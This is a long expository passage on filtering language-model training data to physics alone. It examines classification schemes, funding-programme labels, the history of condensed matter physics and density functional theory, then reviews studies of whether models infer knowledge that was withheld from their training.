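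The high figure for condensed matter seems to conflict with the idea that its borders are blurred, though staying inside a huge subfield is easier than staying inside a small one. The census is more useful as a warning against filtering by author. A list of known physicists would also bring in their writing on other subjects, and according to the census, many people with a physics background now work on subjects such as biology and finance.

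### From PACS to PhySH

The ten subfields come from the Physics and Astronomy Classification Scheme (PACS), which physics journals used for about 40 years. According to Smith, the American Institute of Physics and other organisations developed it in the early 1970s. Its top level had ten numbered headings, including 20 for nuclear physics, 60 and 70 for condensed matter, and 80 for interdisciplinary physics and related areas of science and technology. The number of categories below these grew from about 1,600 in 1975 to almost 5,300 in 2010.

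PACS was designed to give each paper one code that described all of it, so its categories combined several ideas at once. Papers on fullerenes, hollow carbon molecules, were spread across ten places, depending on whether they covered the molecules' structure, conductivity, optical properties or production. Few physicists could remember the codes for their own research. The American Institute of Physics stopped updating PACS in 2010, and new subjects soon had no code. Conover, in a news report for APS, gives the example of topological insulators, materials that conduct electricity only on their surface.

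APS replaced PACS in 2016 with Physics Subject Headings, or PhySH. An author submitting a paper picks several plain-English terms from a list of about 3,000, and editors can correct the choice. Conover gives an example of a paper labelled under both systems. It has three PACS codes, one of which covers tunnelling, the Josephson effect, Bose–Einstein condensates, solitons and vortices, and the three PhySH terms "Bose-Einstein condensates", "optical lattices" and "solitons".

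Tagging each paper with several terms is a big improvement for a filter. A developer could keep a paper on the electrical properties of thin films and drop one that has the same terms plus a biological one. PhySH also sorts its terms into 17 disciplines, which correspond to professional divisions within physics, but they overlap so much that they work less well as a filter. Smith counts 3,079 terms and 5,165 listings, so the average term appears in 1.7 disciplines. "Solitons", waves that keep their shape as they travel, appears in six.

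PhySH also defines physics very broadly. Its Biological Physics discipline has 672 terms, or 22% of the vocabulary, while Nuclear Physics has 134. The list in *Physics Subject Headings* includes "parasitic diseases" and "action potential propagation", the way a signal travels along a nerve. However, the vocabulary overstates how much biology the journals contain. Smith found that about 2.5% of the terms had never appeared on a published paper, and that nearly all of these, such as "leaves" and "kinesiology", came from biological physics and soft matter.

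APS's *About PhySH* explains that the terms mainly help APS send a submission to an editor who knows the area and find suitable referees, so authors have good reason to choose them carefully. But a paper on parasites still gets physics terms if a physicist is the right person to review it.

PhySH also has limited coverage. According to Smith, about 70,000 papers had PhySH terms by 2020, all published by APS. A developer could train a classifier on them, but would have to find examples of non-physics elsewhere, since APS had accepted all of these papers as physics.

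### Semantic Scholar's fields

For papers from other publishers, a developer can use labels that a program has already assigned. Semantic Scholar, the Allen Institute for AI's free search engine for scientific papers, sorts papers into broad fields such as physics, chemistry, materials science and biology. *New open source field of study classifier S2FOS*, by MacMillan and Feldman, describes the simple classifier it uses. S2FOS counts strings of up to five characters in a paper's title and abstract, gives each string a weight and adds up the results for each field. It can assign a paper up to three fields.

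To get training examples for S2FOS, the Semantic Scholar team labelled many journals and conferences by hand, then gave each paper the label of its journal or conference. S2FOS therefore learned the journals' definition of physics, just as a classifier trained on arXiv's labels learns arXiv's definition. If the team labelled a journal as physics, any papers it published on cell membranes became examples of physics.

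MacMillan and Feldman had people choose every field they considered reasonable for each of 500 papers, and counted the classifier as correct if it assigned any of those fields. It scored 86%. The labels it replaced, from Microsoft's discontinued index of papers, scored 74%, but only 279 of the papers had Microsoft labels, so the two figures don't cover the same set of papers.

This is a lenient test for a filter, because a biophysics paper labelled both physics and medicine counts as correct whether the reviewers chose only physics or only medicine. The sample also favoured papers that people look up often, whereas a training corpus would include many that hardly anyone reads. The team set the classifier's thresholds to keep precision at or above 90% for papers with abstracts and 80% for those with only a title.

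Many papers get no label. S2FOS covers only English, and MacMillan and Feldman report that it gives predictions for about 90% of the English-language papers. *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform* (2023) notes that many records in the wider collection remain unclassified for lack of information. An allowlist would exclude any physics papers among them.

### OpenAlex's topics

OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly works, has much finer labels and replaced its classifier in October 2026. OpenAlex's *Topics* describes a hierarchy of 4 domains, 26 fields, 252 subfields and 4,516 topics. To make the topics, OpenAlex grouped papers that often cite one another and had a language model name each group. It then assigned each topic to one subfield, using the categories of Scopus, a commercial index.

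The new classifier is a language model with about eight billion parameters. It was trained on two million works that a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, had labeled by topic. It uses a work's title, abstract and journal name to assign up to three topics, each with a probability. The old classifier also used citations, and it predicted a work's citation group instead of what the text was about.

| Test | Classifier until October 2026 | Current classifier |
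|---|---|---|
| Topic matches the choice of two AI judges | 24.8% | 81.7% |
| Field matches the choice of two AI judges | 44.0% | 89.6% |
| Field matches the arXiv category that authors chose | 75% | 83% |

The comparisons in the first two rows are biased toward the new classifier, as OpenAlex acknowledges, because the judges saw only the title and abstract and the old classifier had a different target. The arXiv row is a fairer comparison and shows a much smaller improvement. The new classifier still puts about one paper in six in a different field from the one its authors chose. In some of those cases both choices will be defensible, for instance where condensed matter meets materials science.

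The model's probabilities may help more than its labels. OpenAlex reports that the model gives its main topic a probability of at least 90% for about 64% of works, and that this topic is right for 94.5% of those. If the 81.7% in the table applies to the same mix of works, the main topic is right for only about 59% of the remaining works. A developer could accept the high-probability physics labels and send the rest to a stronger model or a person.

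A paper's main topic can hide what else it contains. The review article *OpenAlex* (2025) gives the example of a paper on the regulation of animal cruelty in China, whose labels included nothing about law. That example came from the old classifier, but each work still gets a single main subfield, so a paper on the physics of tumour growth may have only a physics label or only a medical one. The second and third topics can reveal the overlap, but dropping every paper with a non-physics topic among its three would be too strict, since the extra topics often have probabilities close to zero. A threshold would work better, such as dropping a paper if its non-physics topics have a total probability above 20%.

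A developer also doesn't have to accept OpenAlex's grouping of its 4,516 topics into fields. One person spending a minute on each description could sort them all in about 75 hours and build a physics list that excludes virology and neural networks. Each topic would still be included or excluded as a whole, including any that cover both physics and chemistry.

OpenAlex indexes datasets as well as papers, and records of individual runs of fusion machines make up most of the works in a few of its physics topics. A model couldn't usefully learn from these records as text, so a developer should restrict the selection to articles, reviews, books and chapters before counting how much physics there is.

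Another project relabelled papers from scratch because OpenAlex's labels got worse on older work. According to *bitnet classifier explorer*, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 assign 44,000 papers to 30 fields and 304 subfields, trained a simple classifier on the results and ran it on 14.6 million papers. The model's labels were sometimes uncertain between materials science and chemistry, and the team kept its alternative answers instead of forcing a choice. The team sent about one paper in ten to a stronger model because the first model's confidence was low. The labelling cost about $245 in total. At that price, a developer who is unhappy with the existing definitions of physics can write a new one and have a model apply it to tens of thousands of examples.

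### Fields for web pages

Web pages have no journal, abstract or reference list, so a classifier can use only the text and the address. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics. They merged rarer topics to keep the list short enough for a person to take in and to give each topic a reasonable share of the web. They put mathematics under Science & Technology, and physics has no topic of its own either. Anyone using these labels to select physics would also get much of the rest of science, as well as papers about language models, since the researchers give their own paper as an example of Science & Technology.

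The Dewey-like codes in *Essential-Web v1.0* separate physics from the other sciences, but decimal schemes like this reflect an older view of physics. Smith points out that the Universal Decimal Classification gives four whole sections to mechanics, now a minor research area, and only 538.9 to condensed matter, which makes up close to half of current basic research. Essential AI's codes stop at three digits, so if its scheme follows the same plan, a developer can't separate condensed matter from the rest of its section. The narrow and middle versions of a physics allowlist differ on that separation.

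Essential AI's published accuracy figures also don't show how accurately its labels identify physics. Its small labelling model comes within 3% of the larger model used to train it, on a measure of how often annotators agree beyond chance, but two models can agree and both be wrong about where physics ends. The measure also combines all twelve kinds of label, including page type and writing quality.

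Precision drops when a subject is rare, and Essential AI found a mathematics code on only 116 million of its pages, about 0.5%. Physics may be no more common. A second classifier, run only on the pages the first one selects, would work with a much more even mix of physics and other subjects. Wettig and colleagues similarly suggest dividing each of their broad topics into smaller ones, which could give physics its own label within Science & Technology.

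## Funding programmes and the making of condensed matter physics

Many papers name their funder, usually in an acknowledgement that includes an award number. The number can be used to find the funder's record of the grant, which names the programme that made the award. This label doesn't depend on the paper's journal or on the author's choice of arXiv category, which arXiv's moderators mostly leave alone. Someone has usually checked the label as part of a funding decision. At the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research in most fields outside medicine, staff may return a physics proposal without review if it falls outside a programme's scope, according to NSF's *MPS Physics Research Programs* (2026).

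A careful check helps a filter only if the funder and the developer define physics the same way, and funders divide physics at least as oddly as arXiv does.

### Condensed matter outside physics

In August 2026, NSF published separate calls for proposals in physics, materials (*MPS Materials Research Programs*, 2026) and chemistry (*MPS Chemistry Research Programs*, 2026).

| Call | Expected funding | Programmes | Programmes near a border |
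|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | $180 million | 15 | Physics of Living Systems |
| Materials | $100 million | 8 | Condensed Matter Physics; Polymers; Biomaterials; Solid State and Materials Chemistry |
| Chemistry | $150 million | 9 | Chemistry of Life Processes; Macromolecular, Supramolecular and Nanochemistry |

The physics call doesn't cover condensed matter physics, one of the largest parts of the discipline. A developer who kept only papers funded by the physics programmes would get particle physics, gravitation, nuclear physics, plasmas, atomic physics and quantum information, but lose most research on semiconductors, magnets and superconductors.

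The same filter would admit a good deal of biology. NSF's *Physics of Living Systems* describes a programme that covers gene regulation, metabolism, communication between cells, evolution and the origin of life, and that encourages work on artificial life and artificial intelligence. NSF gives particular weight to projects whose biological results also add to physics, but a model trained on the resulting papers would still learn about gene regulation.

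The developer could add the materials call to recover condensed matter, but would then have to choose among its eight programmes. Accepting only Condensed Matter Physics would leave out purely theoretical work. According to NSF's *Condensed Matter Physics*, this programme covers superconductivity, magnetism and quantum fluids, as well as soft matter such as colloids and granular materials, but it supports experiments, or experiments combined with theory. Condensed Matter and Materials Theory is a separate programme, and its topics span those of the other seven. A theorist's paper on superconductors and another's on biomaterials can therefore have the same programme label.

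Research on long-chain molecules can be funded under several programme labels. A physicist could apply to Polymers, to Condensed Matter Physics (which includes soft matter) or to the theory programme. A project on a material for implants would suit Biomaterials, a more chemical project would suit the macromolecular programme in the chemistry call, and a project on molecules inside cells would suit Physics of Living Systems. Researchers can submit only one proposal a year across the eight materials programmes, so they have to pick the best fit. Their choice depends partly on the material's intended use, which may have little effect on the content of their later papers.

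The materials call also lists neural networks among the breakthroughs that came from NSF's investments in materials research. A developer who wants to keep text about AI out of the training data can't assume that work funded by a materials grant is unrelated to AI.

### What the reorganisation changed

Changes in programme names could make old grants hard to compare with new ones. *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions* (Science, May 2025) reported that NSF would also drastically reduce the number of programmes within those divisions. The list of divisions in Eos' *NSF Plans to Abolish Divisions* includes one each for physics, chemistry and materials research.

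For these subjects, the change has so far been mostly administrative. Luo and Berkowitz explain in *A message from NSF MPS leadership on reorganization and merit review changes* that the five divisions in mathematics and the physical sciences became sections covering the same five fields. Materials research now has two sections, A and B.

The programmes have also stayed fairly stable. All seven areas listed in NSF's *Division of Materials Research*, an archived call, are programmes in the new call, which adds theory. Every subfield in the 2023 call from NSF's *Division of Physics* still has a programme. Chemistry changed more. It still has nine programmes, but the list no longer includes Environmental Chemical Sciences, which appears in an older call from NSF's *Division of Chemistry*, or the two halves of Chemical Structure, Dynamics and Mechanisms. A developer would need a short table to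 match the old names with the new ones.

Biology may cause more trouble. Applicants used to choose a biology programme, but now they apply through a single NSF call and staff sort the proposals. This could make the labels more consistent, but less informative if the public record of an award lists only the call.

### Energy money

The Department of Energy (DOE) is the other main American funder here. Its Basic Energy Sciences programme pays for research and runs large X-ray and neutron facilities. *DOE Basic Energy Sciences Program Overview for Office of Science Advisory Committee* (Nair and Schwartz, 2026) divides the programme into materials, chemistry (with geosciences and biosciences) and the facilities.

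The materials and chemistry divisions of DOE's Basic Energy Sciences programme both mix disciplines. According to the DOE Office of Science's *Basic Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the materials division received $466 million for 2026, including $199 million for condensed matter and materials physics and $79 million for discovering and making new materials. In the chemistry division, $141 million went to an activity that DOE places "at the boundary of chemistry and physics". It covers atoms and molecules "in full quantum detail", and a developer could reasonably count much of it as physics.

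The names of the smaller programmes can mislead. DOE Office of Science's *Biomolecular Materials* describes a programme that uses ideas from biology, such as self-repair, to design materials that work in harsher conditions than living things tolerate. The programme does not fund biological or biomedical research, tissue engineering, or studies of how organisms assemble their own materials. A filter that searched programme names for biological words would drop these grants, even though they may contain less biology than NSF's Physics of Living Systems grants. The filter should, however, drop the grants in DOE Office of Science's *Physical Biosciences*, which fund work on enzymes, metabolism and plant cell walls.

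Acknowledgements of the facilities are even less useful because they identify the machine rather than the subject. The facilities received $1.41 billion of the programme's $2.53 billion for 2026, or about 56%, and Nair and Schwartz count more than 15,000 users a year. A biologist studying a protein's structure and a physicist studying a magnet may both thank the same X-ray source, so a filter should ignore these acknowledgements.

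DOE has also been reorganising. *DOE Reorganizes Office of Science* (McKenzie, 2026) reported that a chart released in March combined the offices for high energy physics and nuclear physics. An August chart (DOE Office of Science, 2026) still shows two offices, though the same person heads both, and it keeps the materials and chemistry divisions. If the offices fully merged, a developer who wanted particle physics without nuclear physics could no longer separate the two by office name.

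The European Research Council, Europe's main funder of basic research, divides the fields in yet another way. Its panel for condensed matter physics also considers proposals on fluids, nanoscience and biological physics, while a panel for synthetic chemistry handles many proposals on new materials.

### How solid state physics came together

These funders mix disciplines partly because physicists had already combined them. Kohn (1999), in *An Essay on Condensed Matter Physics in the Twentieth Century*, recalls that crystallography, metallurgy, elasticity and magnetism were largely separate sciences in 1900. Physicists combined them into "solid state physics" only in the 1940s. Harvard had no course called solid state physics until 1949, although J. H. Van Vleck taught magnetism there several times in the 1930s and 1940s.

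Physicists formed the new field partly for professional reasons. Many physicists worked for companies on metals, magnets and electronic components, and some felt that their profession had little place for them. Martin (2012), in *A Good Name and Great Riches*, quotes a 1943 complaint by Oliver Buckley, then president of Bell Telephone Laboratories, that the word "physics" failed to convey what physicists did. The American Physical Society (APS) founded its division of solid state physics in 1947, according to Physics Today's *A good name rather than great riches* (2015).

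Condensed matter physics began as a group of people who worked on solids, with no single theory or method in common. Metallurgy kept its close ties to engineering, and crystallography to chemistry, after they joined physics. The field has never had a clean border that a better classifier could recover, which is a large part of why a filter has so much trouble with it.

In 1978 the APS council renamed the division "condensed matter physics". Kohn treats the new name as broadening the field to include liquids. Martin, a historian of physics, disagrees, arguing in *What's in a Name Change?* that "solid state physics", "condensed matter physics" and "materials science" each came from a different view of what physics is. On this account, "condensed matter" emphasised the field's intellectual unity at a time when, as Martin writes elsewhere, government funding for materials research had technological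 goals.

Kohn's and Martin's accounts have different consequences for a filter. If Kohn is right, a developer can treat the old and new names as one subject, with some liquids added. If Martin is right, the names also reflect what researchers thought their work was for, and two similar experiments on the same alloy could have different labels. The funding programmes fit Martin's account better. NSF puts condensed matter physics under materials research, and DOE has a single activity called Condensed Matter and Materials Physics, so both agencies use the physicists' name within a structure organised around materials.

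Condensed matter physics also changed what counted as physics. Martin (2019), in *When condensed matter physics became king*, notes that the field didn't exist before the Second World War, yet its division has been the largest in APS for decades. Martin adds that its rise brought new ideas about who should count as a physicist. APS now has separate divisions for materials physics, polymer physics, chemical physics, biological physics and soft matter, so a filter based on APS's divisions would define physics about as broadly as PhySH does.

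### What a grant adds to a filter

DOE's budget request lists nine recent accomplishments of Basic Energy Sciences, which give a rough idea of how wide a range of work one funder's label can cover. The fields in the right-hand column are approximate.

| Result | Field |
|---|---|
| Automatic tuning of the electron beam at an X-ray laser | Accelerator physics, machine learning |
| Unexpected magnetic behaviour in rare-earth pyrochlores | Condensed matter physics |
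| A compact laser that uses electron beams from a plasma | Accelerator and plasma physics |
| A "quantum echo" in superconducting niobium | Condensed matter physics |
| A clay membrane that separates lithium from salt water | Materials chemistry |
| A record-quality electron beam at an X-ray source | Accelerator physics |
| Berkelocene, the first compound with a berkelium–carbon bond | Chemistry |
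| Tools and data for predicting the shapes of metal complexes | Computational chemistry, machine learning |
| Graphene that is both a superconductor and a magnet | Condensed matter physics |

Six of the nine results are physics, so a filter that accepted everything from this funder would have a precision of about 67% on this list. Two of the nine also involve machine learning. The precision across all of the funder's work could be quite different, because nine is a tiny sample and DOE picked these results to impress Congress.

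For a small grant to one researcher, the specific award should be a better guide to a paper's discipline than the funder. Large awards are harder to classify. The lithium membrane came from an Energy Frontier Research Center, which DOE designed for teams from several disciplines. Another DOE centre, C2QA, helped introduce tantalum as a material for qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and Nair and Schwartz report that its qubits have held information for up to 1.7 milliseconds. Such a centre can produce papers on quantum states, depositing metal films and designing circuits. All three could cite the same award, though only the first is clearly physics.

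Papers from DOE's national laboratories have a similar problem, because many cite the contract for running the whole laboratory. OSTI, DOE's public repository of research reports and papers, can supply the sponsoring office's name, but an office such as Basic Energy Sciences is too broad for its name to show whether a paper is physics.

Grants are therefore more useful for checking borderline papers than as an allowlist. Suppose a developer has 1,000 papers on soft matter and would count 700 of them as physics. Of the 1,000, 60% name a grant the developer can trace, and classifying those papers by the grant's programme is correct 80% of the time.

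| Rule | Papers kept | Physics among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore grants | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 100% |
| Drop papers with a non-physics grant | 772 | 616 | 80% | 88% |
| Keep only papers with a physics grant | 372 | 336 | 90% | 48% |

The strictest rule gives the cleanest corpus but discards more than half the physics, and the losses would be uneven. Older papers often list no grant, company researchers may not have one, and many countries' funding records are hard to match with NSF's or DOE's. Textbooks and web pages rarely have a grant, so the rule would remove nearly all the material that explains physics to beginners.

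Papers with several grants raise the same problem as papers cross-listed on arXiv. If a biophysicist acknowledges both a physics programme and a health agency in every paper, a strict rule removes their work on pure mechanics and a loose one lets in their medical work.

A grant also describes what researchers planned to do. NSF encourages requests for up to five years of support, long enough for a project to change direction, and it "strongly encourages" proposals that connect different fields. When a paper's field is unclear, a developer could give a classifier both the grant's public summary and the paper's abstract. If the summary describes a planned study of polymer flow but the abstract is about bacteria, the classifier should rely on the abstract.

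## Density functional theory, one method used in four disciplines

Even if every label were correct, a model trained only on papers that any physicist would accept as physics would learn a good deal about other disciplines. Many physics papers explain methods that work equally well on chemical and biological problems.

Density functional theory (DFT) is the most popular method for calculating how electrons arrange themselves in atoms, molecules and solids, according to *A half century of density functional theory* (Zangwill, 2015). It came from physics. *Inhomogeneous Electron Gas* (Hohenberg and Kohn, 1964) laid the foundation in *Physical Review*, and Kohn and Lu Sham published the working equations in the same journal a year later. Kohn was a solid state theorist who had been thinking about metal alloys, but the work won him half of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A filter that selects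 physics journals can miss physics published elsewhere. It would also keep these two papers, as intended, and so let in a tool of modern chemistry.

### Why the exact equation is out of reach

The Schrödinger equation governs the electrons in any atom, molecule or solid:

*HΨ = EΨ*

The wavefunction *Ψ* depends on the positions of all the electrons at once, and its square gives the probability of each arrangement. *E* is the total energy. *H* combines the electrons' kinetic energy, their attraction to the nuclei and their repulsion from one another. The calculation treats the nuclei as fixed because they are much heavier than the electrons.

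Without the repulsion, a physicist could solve the equation for one electron at a time. With it, each electron's behaviour depends on all the others, so *Ψ* for *N* electrons is a single function of 3*N* coordinates. Kohn (1999), in *Nobel Lecture*, estimates what this costs. If describing *Ψ* takes *p* numbers per coordinate, the whole function takes *p*^(3*N*) numbers. Even with *p* = 3, a very coarse description, the total grows quickly:

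| Electrons | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3³ = 27 |
| 6 | 3¹⁸ ≈ 390 million |
| 14 (one silicon atom) | 3⁴² ≈ 10²⁰ |
| 100 | 3³⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹⁴³ |

Each extra electron multiplies the total by 27. Chemists have ways to reduce the work, but Kohn estimated in 1999 that accurate wavefunction methods were still limited in practice to roughly ten atoms.

### Replacing the wavefunction with the density

DFT works with the electron density *n*(**r**), the concentration of electrons at each point **r** in space. The density depends on only three coordinates, however many electrons there are. Hohenberg and Kohn proved two theorems about the density in the ground state, the state of lowest energy.

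One theorem shows that the density contains all the information in the original problem. If we know *n*(**r**), we can in principle recover *v*(**r**), the potential that describes the pull of the nuclei, apart from a constant that makes no difference. The proof is short. Suppose two different potentials, *v*₁ and *v*₂, had the same ground-state density, with energies *E*₁ and *E*₂. The ground state for *v*₂ is the wrong state for *v*₁, so using it there must give an energy above *E*₁:

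*E*₁ < *E*₂ + ∫(*v*₁ − *v*₂) *n* d**r**

Swapping the two potentials gives:

*E*₂ < *E*₁ + ∫(*v*₂ − *v*₁) *n* d**r**

Adding these lines cancels the integrals and leaves *E*₁ + *E*₂ < *E*₁ + *E*₂, which is impossible.

The other theorem turns this into a way of finding the energy. The ground-state energy is the lowest value that any density can give to

∫*v*(**r**) *n*(**r**) d**r** + *F*[*n*]

where *F* is a functional, a rule that takes a whole function and returns one number. *F* covers the electrons' kinetic energy and mutual repulsion, and it doesn't depend on *v*. A silicon crystal and an enzyme therefore have the same *F*. They differ only in how many electrons they have and in where the nuclei are and what charges they carry. This is why a theory that began with alloys also works for drugs, and why a filter can't keep the physics of DFT while removing the chemistry.

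### The Kohn–Sham equations

Nobody knows a usable exact formula for *F*. Kohn and Sham split the energy into terms that they could calculate and one that they had to approximate:

- *T*ₛ[*n*], the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that have the same density but don't repel one another
- ∫*v*(**r**) *n*(**r**) d**r**, the attraction between electrons and nuclei
- ½∬*n*(**r**) *n*(**r′**)/|**r** − **r′**| d**r** d**r′**, the Hartree energy, which is the ordinary electrical repulsion of the electron cloud with itself
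- *E*ₓ꜀[*n*], the exchange-correlation energy, which covers everything else, including the way electrons avoid one another

Finding the density that minimises this total means solving an equation for one imaginary electron at a time:

[−½∇² + *v*(**r**) + *v*_H(**r**) + *v*ₓ꜀(**r**)] *φ*ⱼ(**r**) = *ε*ⱼ *φ*ⱼ(**r**)

Here −½∇² gives the kinetic energy, *v* is the pull of the nuclei, *v*_H is the repulsion from the electron cloud, and *v*ₓ꜀ is the exchange-correlation potential. Each solution *φ*ⱼ is an orbital with energy *ε*ⱼ, and adding up the squares of the occupied orbitals gives the density.

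The equation is circular because *v*_H and *v*ₓ꜀ depend on the density, which is calculated from the equation's solutions. A program therefore starts with a guessed density, solves for the orbitals, calculates a new density from them and repeats until the density stops changing. It then calculates the total energy, including the repulsion between nuclei.

The result would be exact if we knew *E*ₓ꜀, which Zangwill thinks is probably unknowable. Kohn and Sham proposed the local density approximation, which treats each tiny volume as part of a uniform electron gas of the same density. Kohn reports that this approximation usually gives bond lengths to within about 1%, but the energy needed to separate bonded atoms only to within 10–20%.

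The local approximation was good enough for many solids but not for most chemistry, which needs energies accurate to about 0.1 electronvolts (eV). It overestimated the binding energies of molecules by 1–2 eV. In the 1980s, physicists and chemists developed better approximations that also use how steeply the density changes, and the chemist Axel Becke's version cut the error in bond energies by 75%. Most chemists took up DFT only after that.

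The amount of computation DFT requires grows with the square or cube of the number of atoms, so doubling the number of atoms multiplies it by four to eight. In 1999, DFT could already handle systems of 100 to 1,000 atoms.

### The same calculation in four places

To use DFT, a researcher chooses the nuclei, places them and compares the resulting energies.

| System | What the researcher compares | What this predicts |
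|---|---|---|
| Silicon crystal | The same crystal at several atomic spacings | Size and stiffness of the crystal |
| Molecule on a metal surface | Molecule attached; molecule and metal apart | How strongly the molecule sticks |
| Battery electrode | Electrode with and without lithium; lithium metal | Voltage |
| Enzyme's active site | Atoms at successive stages of a reaction | Which route the reaction takes |

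Silicon is the easiest case, because its repeating unit can be as small as two atoms. DFT gets the spacing between atoms right but poorly predicts the band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Zangwill notes that the orbital energies *ε*ⱼ don't predict band gaps correctly, and Kohn–Sham theory doesn't imply that they should.

Molecules on metal surfaces matter because many industrial catalysts are metals. A catalyst must hold a molecule strongly enough for it to react, but not so strongly that it stays and blocks the surface. Kohn describes a similar calculation on methanol inside a zeolite, a porous mineral that the chemical industry uses as a catalyst. The calculation showed where the methanol binds and how much energy it needs to react.

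An enzyme is usually too big to calculate in full, so researchers apply DFT to the atoms where the reaction happens and use a cruder method for the rest. Zangwill gives two examples. One followed the breaking of an oxygen–oxygen bond in cytochrome c oxidase, a protein complex that cells use in respiration. The other combined DFT with a classical simulation of moving atoms to explain why aspirin blocks one form of an enzyme much more than a closely related form. Training a model only on texts about crystals would still teach it the quantum part of the second calculation.

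### A battery voltage from three energies

The electrode is the simplest of the four to work through in numbers. Take a battery with lithium metal on one side and iron phosphate on the other. As it discharges, lithium atoms leave the metal and settle inside the iron phosphate, turning it into lithium iron phosphate. Each lithium atom sends one electron around the outside circuit, so the energy released per atom equals the electron's charge *e* times the voltage *V*:

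*eV* = *E*(iron phosphate) + *E*(lithium metal) − *E*(lithium iron phosphate)

If the energies are in electronvolts, the answer is already in volts. Suppose DFT gives these values, which are round numbers chosen for illustration:

| Material | Energy per lithium atom transferred |
|---|---|
| Iron phosphate | −43.1 eV |
| Lithium metal | −1.9 eV |
| Lithium iron phosphate | −48.0 eV |

The voltage is then −43.1 − 1.9 + 48.0 = 3.0 volts. This is an average over the whole discharge, because the calculation compares only a fully charged electrode with a fully discharged one. The calculation also leaves out temperature, which makes little difference here.

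The measured voltage is about 3.45 volts, so the calculated one is 0.45 volts, or 13%, too low. The simpler approximations typically produce errors of about this size for this material, because they spread the iron's electrons out too much. Researchers can add a correction for those electrons that brings the result much closer to the measured value.

The answer is as good as it is because the two phosphates are similar enough that much of the error cancels. The voltage is a small difference between large numbers, so a 1% error in the energy of lithium iron phosphate alone would change it by 0.48 volts. If all three energies were wrong by 1% in the same direction, the voltage would change by only 0.03 volts.

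A physics-only model could learn this whole procedure from condensed matter papers and apply it to compounds it had never read about. Zangwill describes a project that used DFT to predict which of a set of three-element compounds that nobody had made would be stable, and later experiments contradicted only one prediction. Learning DFT would restore some of the usefulness that the model loses by training only on physics, but it also means that a developer can't assume the model is ignorant of chemistry.

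Removing DFT itself from the training data would also remove a lot of physics. In one December 1990 issue of *Physical Review B*, the leading journal of condensed matter physics, 32 of the 112 articles (29%) reported calculations with the local density approximation or compared new experiments with such calculations.

### Could a model work out the rest?

Since quantum mechanics yields battery voltages, perhaps a capable model could work out the missing disciplines for itself. Paul Dirac seemed to support this idea in 1929 when he wrote, in a passage Zangwill quotes, that the laws behind "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were completely known. But he also acknowledged that the exact equations were far too complicated to solve, and called for approximate methods.

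Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, accepts that the same laws govern everything, but denies that anyone could "start from those laws and reconstruct the universe." The attempt fails, Anderson argues, because of scale and complexity. Large collections of particles behave in ways that nobody would predict from the particles alone. *Fifty years of 'More is different'* applies this to chemistry, which obeys the laws of physics but can't be inferred from them. (Anderson was also in the audience at Bell Labs for an early talk on DFT. Hohenberg, who gave it, recalled "no enthusiasm.")

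Dirac was describing what the laws determine, and Anderson what people can construct from them, so the two don't really contradict each other. DFT supports Dirac in that one general method covers a large part of chemistry. But researchers didn't develop the method by deduction alone. They improved its approximations by checking them against known atoms and molecules, and the best current versions include terms fitted to data. A physics-only model wouldn't have to repeat that work, because the physics literature explains which approximations to use.

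For a filter, it helps to distinguish knowing a method from being able to compute with it, since both can count as "knowing chemistry". A model can learn the method from text, and a physics corpus would cover it in full. A language model can't do the arithmetic for a hundred atoms unaided, but it could run one of the many DFT programs if it had access to a computer. The developer can withhold that access, but this is a restriction on tools and is separate from filtering the corpus.

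The third is knowing empirical facts, such as how to synthesise a compound, how poisonous it is or which organisms exist. DFT can help explain why a drug binds to an enzyme, but predicting a poisonous dose would also require knowing how the body absorbs the compound, breaks it down and gets rid of it. A bacterium contains about 10¹¹ atoms, 100 million times as many as in a 1,000-atom calculation. If the computation required grows with the square or cube of the number of atoms, a single snapshot of the bacterium would take 10¹⁶ to 10²⁴ times as much. Even then, the researcher would have to supply the positions of the atoms, because the Schrödinger equation doesn't determine which DNA sequences evolution happened to produce.

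So a filter should be best at withholding facts that depend on history or on very large systems, and worst at withholding the energies and structures of small molecules. But it withholds a fact only if no physics paper states it. Condensed matter physicists used DFT to predict a new superconductor and then made it. A paper about such a discovery would normally explain how the material was made, so the model could read the synthesis instead of having to derive it.

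### Experiments on withheld knowledge

Researchers have also tested whether models can infer facts that are not explicit in their training data. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five cities given code names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and none of the documents revealed which city a code name stood for. The model named the correct city 56% of the time on average. It also gave 57% probability to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

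In another test, Treutlein and colleagues trained models on individual coin flips and could usually tell from a model's answers whether its coin came up heads 70% or 80% of the time. But the models did poorly on more complicated mathematical functions, and the researchers thought models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that mattered for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and both are now far behind current models.

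The city result is striking, but GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris, including its location and food, and only had to connect this information to a new name. A physics-only model would lack that background for most of biology. *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning* (2024) found weaker abilities. Models had much more trouble combining facts into new knowledge when the facts came from training than when they were in the prompt. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) was more positive, finding that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later.

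The most direct evidence comes from Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models on games in which nobody was ever in check, then tested them on positions with a check. The models had learned most of what makes a good reply, but only part of the rule that a player must escape check. Among the legal replies, they ranked the human player's move first in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for models trained on ordinary games. In pairs of positions where the same two moves swapped legality, they preferred the legal move in both positions 65–78% of the time, compared with 93–97% for the models trained on ordinary games.

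Conventions were harder to infer from context. Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in which a digit marks where a ring of atoms closes. A model that had seen these strings but never been trained to predict the closing digit gave it a probability of 0.0004 where it belonged. Just two steps of training on the missing digits raised this to 0.36.

Larger models showed the same pattern. Marosi and Antal removed nearly all text about Rust, a programming language, from the training data of a model with 7 billion parameters. The filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for an unfiltered model. When they added the Rust text back, the filtered model closed half the gap using about 2% of the training data that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy.

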